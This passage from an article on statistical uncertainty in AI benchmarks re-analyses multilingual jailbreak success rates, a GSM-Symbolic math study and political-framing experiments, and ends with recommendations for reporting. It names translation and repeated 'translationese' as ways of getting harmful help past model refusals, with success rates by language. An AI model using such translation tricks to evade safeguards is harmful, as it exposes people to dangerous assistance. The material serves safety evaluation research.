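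The open model Apertus-8B gave harmful help on 10.1% of roughly 170,000 translated HarmBench prompts. The textbook formula would give an interval of ±0.14 points, but the published interval is 8.4% to 11.9%, about twelve times as wide.

Step 3 also works in reverse, as a way of measuring ρ. The published interval for Apertus-8B corresponds to about 1,140 independent observations. With hundreds of variants per seed, this is close to the ceiling of m / ρ, so ρ is about 200 / 1,140, or 0.17. The same calculation for five models gives:

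| Model | Translated HarmBench prompts | Effective number | ρ, HarmBench | ρ, WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3% (4.5 to 6.1) | 3,010 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% (12.2 to 15.2) | 2,020 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% (3.3 to 5.2) | 1,710 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1% (8.4 to 11.9) | 1,140 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Apertus-70B | 13.0% (11.1 to 15.1) | 1,090 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

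These values are rough because the published intervals are rounded and some seeds have more variants than others. They are still useful because nearly all pairs of variants of one seed are in different languages, so the values mostly reflect agreement across languages. For translated harmful requests, 0.1 and 0.3 look realistic, and 0.6 looks pessimistic.

Olmo gave no harmful help on the 200 original English HarmBench prompts, but the paper's bootstrap interval of 0.0% to 0.0% understates the uncertainty in that result. With no harmful responses to 200 prompts, the upper bound is 1.5%. This is still far below Olmo's 13.7% on translated prompts, so the difference between the two holds.

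A second comparison, on WildGuardMix, changes the wording of the prompts as well as their language. Translated prompts succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the original English prompts for Olmo, Gemma and both Apertus models. But the translated prompts come from templates with new fillings, while the originals are unaltered. English prompts made from the same templates also succeeded more often than the originals, for example 6.3% against 4.3% for Apertus-8B. When the translated prompts are compared with these English prompts instead, the ratios fall to between 1.7 and 3.3. Translation still makes the models less safe, but part of the published gap comes from rewording.

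Neuwinger and colleagues also tested whether adding local people, groups and events to a prompt changes the success rate. They took one difference per language and treated the languages as the sample. Apertus-8B was 2.25 points less safe on the localised prompts, with an interval of 1.28 to 3.24. This result supports a claim about the same requests in similar languages.

To judge a claim about new requests, a reader can combine Apertus-8B's seed-based intervals for translated prompts (8.4% to 11.9%) and localised prompts (8.4% to 16.5%). Even if the two rates were perfectly correlated across samples of seeds, the interval for the gap would be about −0.2 to 4.4 points. That interval includes zero, so the evidence doesn't establish that localisation makes Apertus-8B less safe on new requests. Localisation clearly lowered Llama's rate, by 2.7 points, with an interval of −3.8 to −1.6 even if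 its two rates are uncorrelated.

### Minionese: rates without intervals

The text of the Minionese paper reports attack success rates without confidence intervals or significance tests, so readers have to calculate their own. Each combination of model, language and type of language change has 385 harmful prompts, one per seed. Two rates near 20% would have to differ by about 5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and each model has 72 rates to compare.

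The main contrasts are much larger than that. For Llama-3.1-8B in Hindi, the rate was 15% for plain translation and 48% for "translationese", which Ifebi and colleagues produced by translating into Hindi, back into English and into Hindi again. Even ignoring the pairing, the margin of error on this 33-point gap is only about 6 points.

Averages over groups of languages also pass the check. Ifebi and colleagues sorted the languages into four tiers by how much training data exists for them. Llama's average rate for plain translation was about 8% across the five Tier 1 languages. At a correlation of 0.6, the interval is 5.8% to 10.2%, far below the average of over 70% in the two lowest tiers.

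The claims about tiers are harder to support, because each tier represents a kind of language with only four or five examples. In Tier 4, Llama's rates were 100% in Yoruba, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 97% in Zulu. The tier's average was just under 80%, so the other two languages, Guaraní and Javanese, must have averaged only about 50%. If these five languages were a random sample of low-resource languages, the interval for the average would start at about 49%. The contrast with Tier 1 would remain, but "nearly 80%" would be a poor prediction for another low-resource language.

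The paper also reports a sharp change between Tiers 2 and 3 in all three models. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and language change in Tier 2 (12 of 16) and 31% of those in Tier 3 (5 of 16). But each tier's 16 combinations come from only four languages, so a test that shuffles the languages between tiers can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/70, or 0.029, even if the tiers separate perfectly. Agreement among the three models doesn't lower that limit, because all three were tested on the same eight languages. Ifebi and colleagues also describe Swahili, one of the four languages in Tier 3, as an outlier. The pattern is plausible, but testing it would take more languages near the boundary.

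### The re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic

No one seems to have published a full re-analysis of a translated safety benchmark. The closest equivalent concerns school mathematics. In GSM-Symbolic, researchers at Apple turned 100 problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the 5,000 variants than on the 100 originals. The researchers took this as evidence that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

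Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all open-weight. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression comparing variants with originals, with a random intercept for each template. They got the intervals by refitting the regression on 2,000 resamples of whole templates. The regression has no term for differences between templates in the effect of the change, but resampling whole templates allows for them.

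Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. After Holm's correction for 20 tests, only the change in phi-2, a small Microsoft model, remained significant. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

#### What the non-significant results mean

It would be wrong to conclude that the other 12 models were unaffected. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average over all 20. Some of the non-significant falls were as large as the significant ones:

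| Model | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | −6.9 points | 0.042 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −7.1 points | 0.078 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | −6.7 points | 0.072 |
| gemma-7b | −0.3 points | 0.954 |

Even for gemma-7b, which showed almost no measured change, the interval ranges from a near halving of the odds of a correct answer to a 70% increase. Each model answered each of the 100 original problems only once, which limits the precision of every comparison, however many variants there are.

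The 19 falls in accuracy are not independent either, since every model was tested on the same 100 problems. Długosz and colleagues analyzed each model separately. To test whether accuracy fell in general, one could resample the templates once for all the models together and average the models' changes in accuracy. For most of the individual models, the published results weaken the claim that accuracy fell, but they leave open whether it fell in general.

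#### Larger numbers in the variants

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. When they added a measure of number size to the regression, four of the eight significant changes lost significance. The estimates moved by different amounts. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between variants and originals:

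| Model | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 |

On the log-odds scale, number size accounts for about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini, but only about a fifth for the two gemma models. The gemma effects lost significance mainly because their p-values were already close to 0.05. Number size therefore partly explains the effect in these four models.

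#### What carries over to safety benchmarks

The structure is the same, with templates in place of seeds and variants in place of translations. A comparison with English on 200 seeds is likewise limited by the 200 English responses, even if the benchmark has 170,000 translated ones. The search for an unintended difference also applies to translated prompts, where the difference might be length, lost meaning or new wording, as in the MSafeTemp comparison above.

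The amount of clustering in GSM-Symbolic doesn't apply to translated safety prompts. The standard deviation between templates in the GSM-Symbolic regressions is 2.2 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.74 between scenarios in the English and Mexican Spanish study. A model's results agree more closely across fifty versions of a math problem with different numbers than across translations of a harmful request. Math problems also have answer keys, so they need no judge. The models in the re-analysis are also old and have at most 27 billion parameters.

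A non-significant result can do more harm in safety work, where a developer may read it as permission to release a model in another language. With a 20% success rate and a correlation of 0.3, ruling out a 5-point gap requires about 345 seeds even if the measured gap is zero, and ruling out a 3-point gap requires about 960.

### A case where most effects survived

Accounting for clusters doesn't always overturn results. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models shift their political stance to match a question's wording. In one experiment, they changed only the contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In another, they wrote questions or statements with assumptions that favoured one side. They measured stance on a five-point scale for ten models, with multiple-choice and free-text answers, which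 gave 40 comparisons.

All 40 comparisons were significant in paired tests, each using 23 combinations of topic and country. But the 23 combinations cover only ten topics, because most topics appear in all three countries studied. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues clustered the results by topic, 38 comparisons remained significant. The other two had effects of 0.37 points for Command A (p = 0.102) and 0.34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (p = 0.164).

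The two comparisons that did not survive are both small effects, but the smallest of the 40, at 0.16 points, did survive. Survival depends on the size of an effect relative to its standard error, called the t statistic, so a reader could have predicted the outcome from the published t statistics. Given how many countries each topic covers, the standard errors would be about 1.63 times as large if countries agreed perfectly. With ten topics, an effect has to be 2.26 standard errors from zero, so any comparison with an original t above 1.63 × 2.26, or 3.7, should survive. The 38 survivors all had t statistics of at least 3.8, and the other two had 2.6 and 2.5.

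In a further experiment, the researchers put a short biography of the user before each question. Stated political ideology had a large effect in every model they analysed. Several effects of race and age were small and lost significance after clustering. With 2,700 biographies, even negligible effects could have tiny p-values when the test counted every response separately.

### How often papers report uncertainty

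*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that about 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. This figure is often cited as the share of benchmarks that use statistics. The review covered many kinds of benchmarks, so the figure is not an estimate for multilingual safety benchmarks. It also includes any test or interval, whether or not the method suited the data.

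The share may have been falling. Długosz and colleagues cite Garces Arias and colleagues (2025), who found that statistical validation became less common between 2022 and 2024 in evaluations of text written by language models.

A published interval may be wrong. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, unusually, gave 95% intervals for many benchmark scores, calculated with the textbook formula for percentages. Later that year, Miller pointed out that this formula is unsuitable when questions are related. For an Anthropic model on the reading test DROP, the design effect was 9.3, so the correct interval is about three times as wide as the one the formula gives.

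### What to report

A paper on a translated safety benchmark should give readers enough information to repeat the check:

- the number of seeds, variants per seed and graded responses, with missing responses listed by language
- how the researchers chose the seeds and languages, and which requests and languages the claim covers
- what the interval treats as independent, and how wide it would be under the textbook formula, so that readers can work out the design effect
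- the rate in every language, and for each gap the number of seeds that succeeded in only one of the two languages
- how many comparisons the researchers made, which of them they planned, and how they corrected for the number
- the judge's error rates in each language, measured against human grades
- a file with the seed identifier, language, model and outcome of every response, which can leave out the harmful text

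For the invented dataset, the main result could read:

"The attack success rate was 20.0% (95% interval 17.2% to 22.8%), averaged over ten named languages, with 300 seed prompts and one response per translation. We calculated the interval from the variation between seed averages, so it applies to similar requests in these ten languages, with the same translation method and judge."
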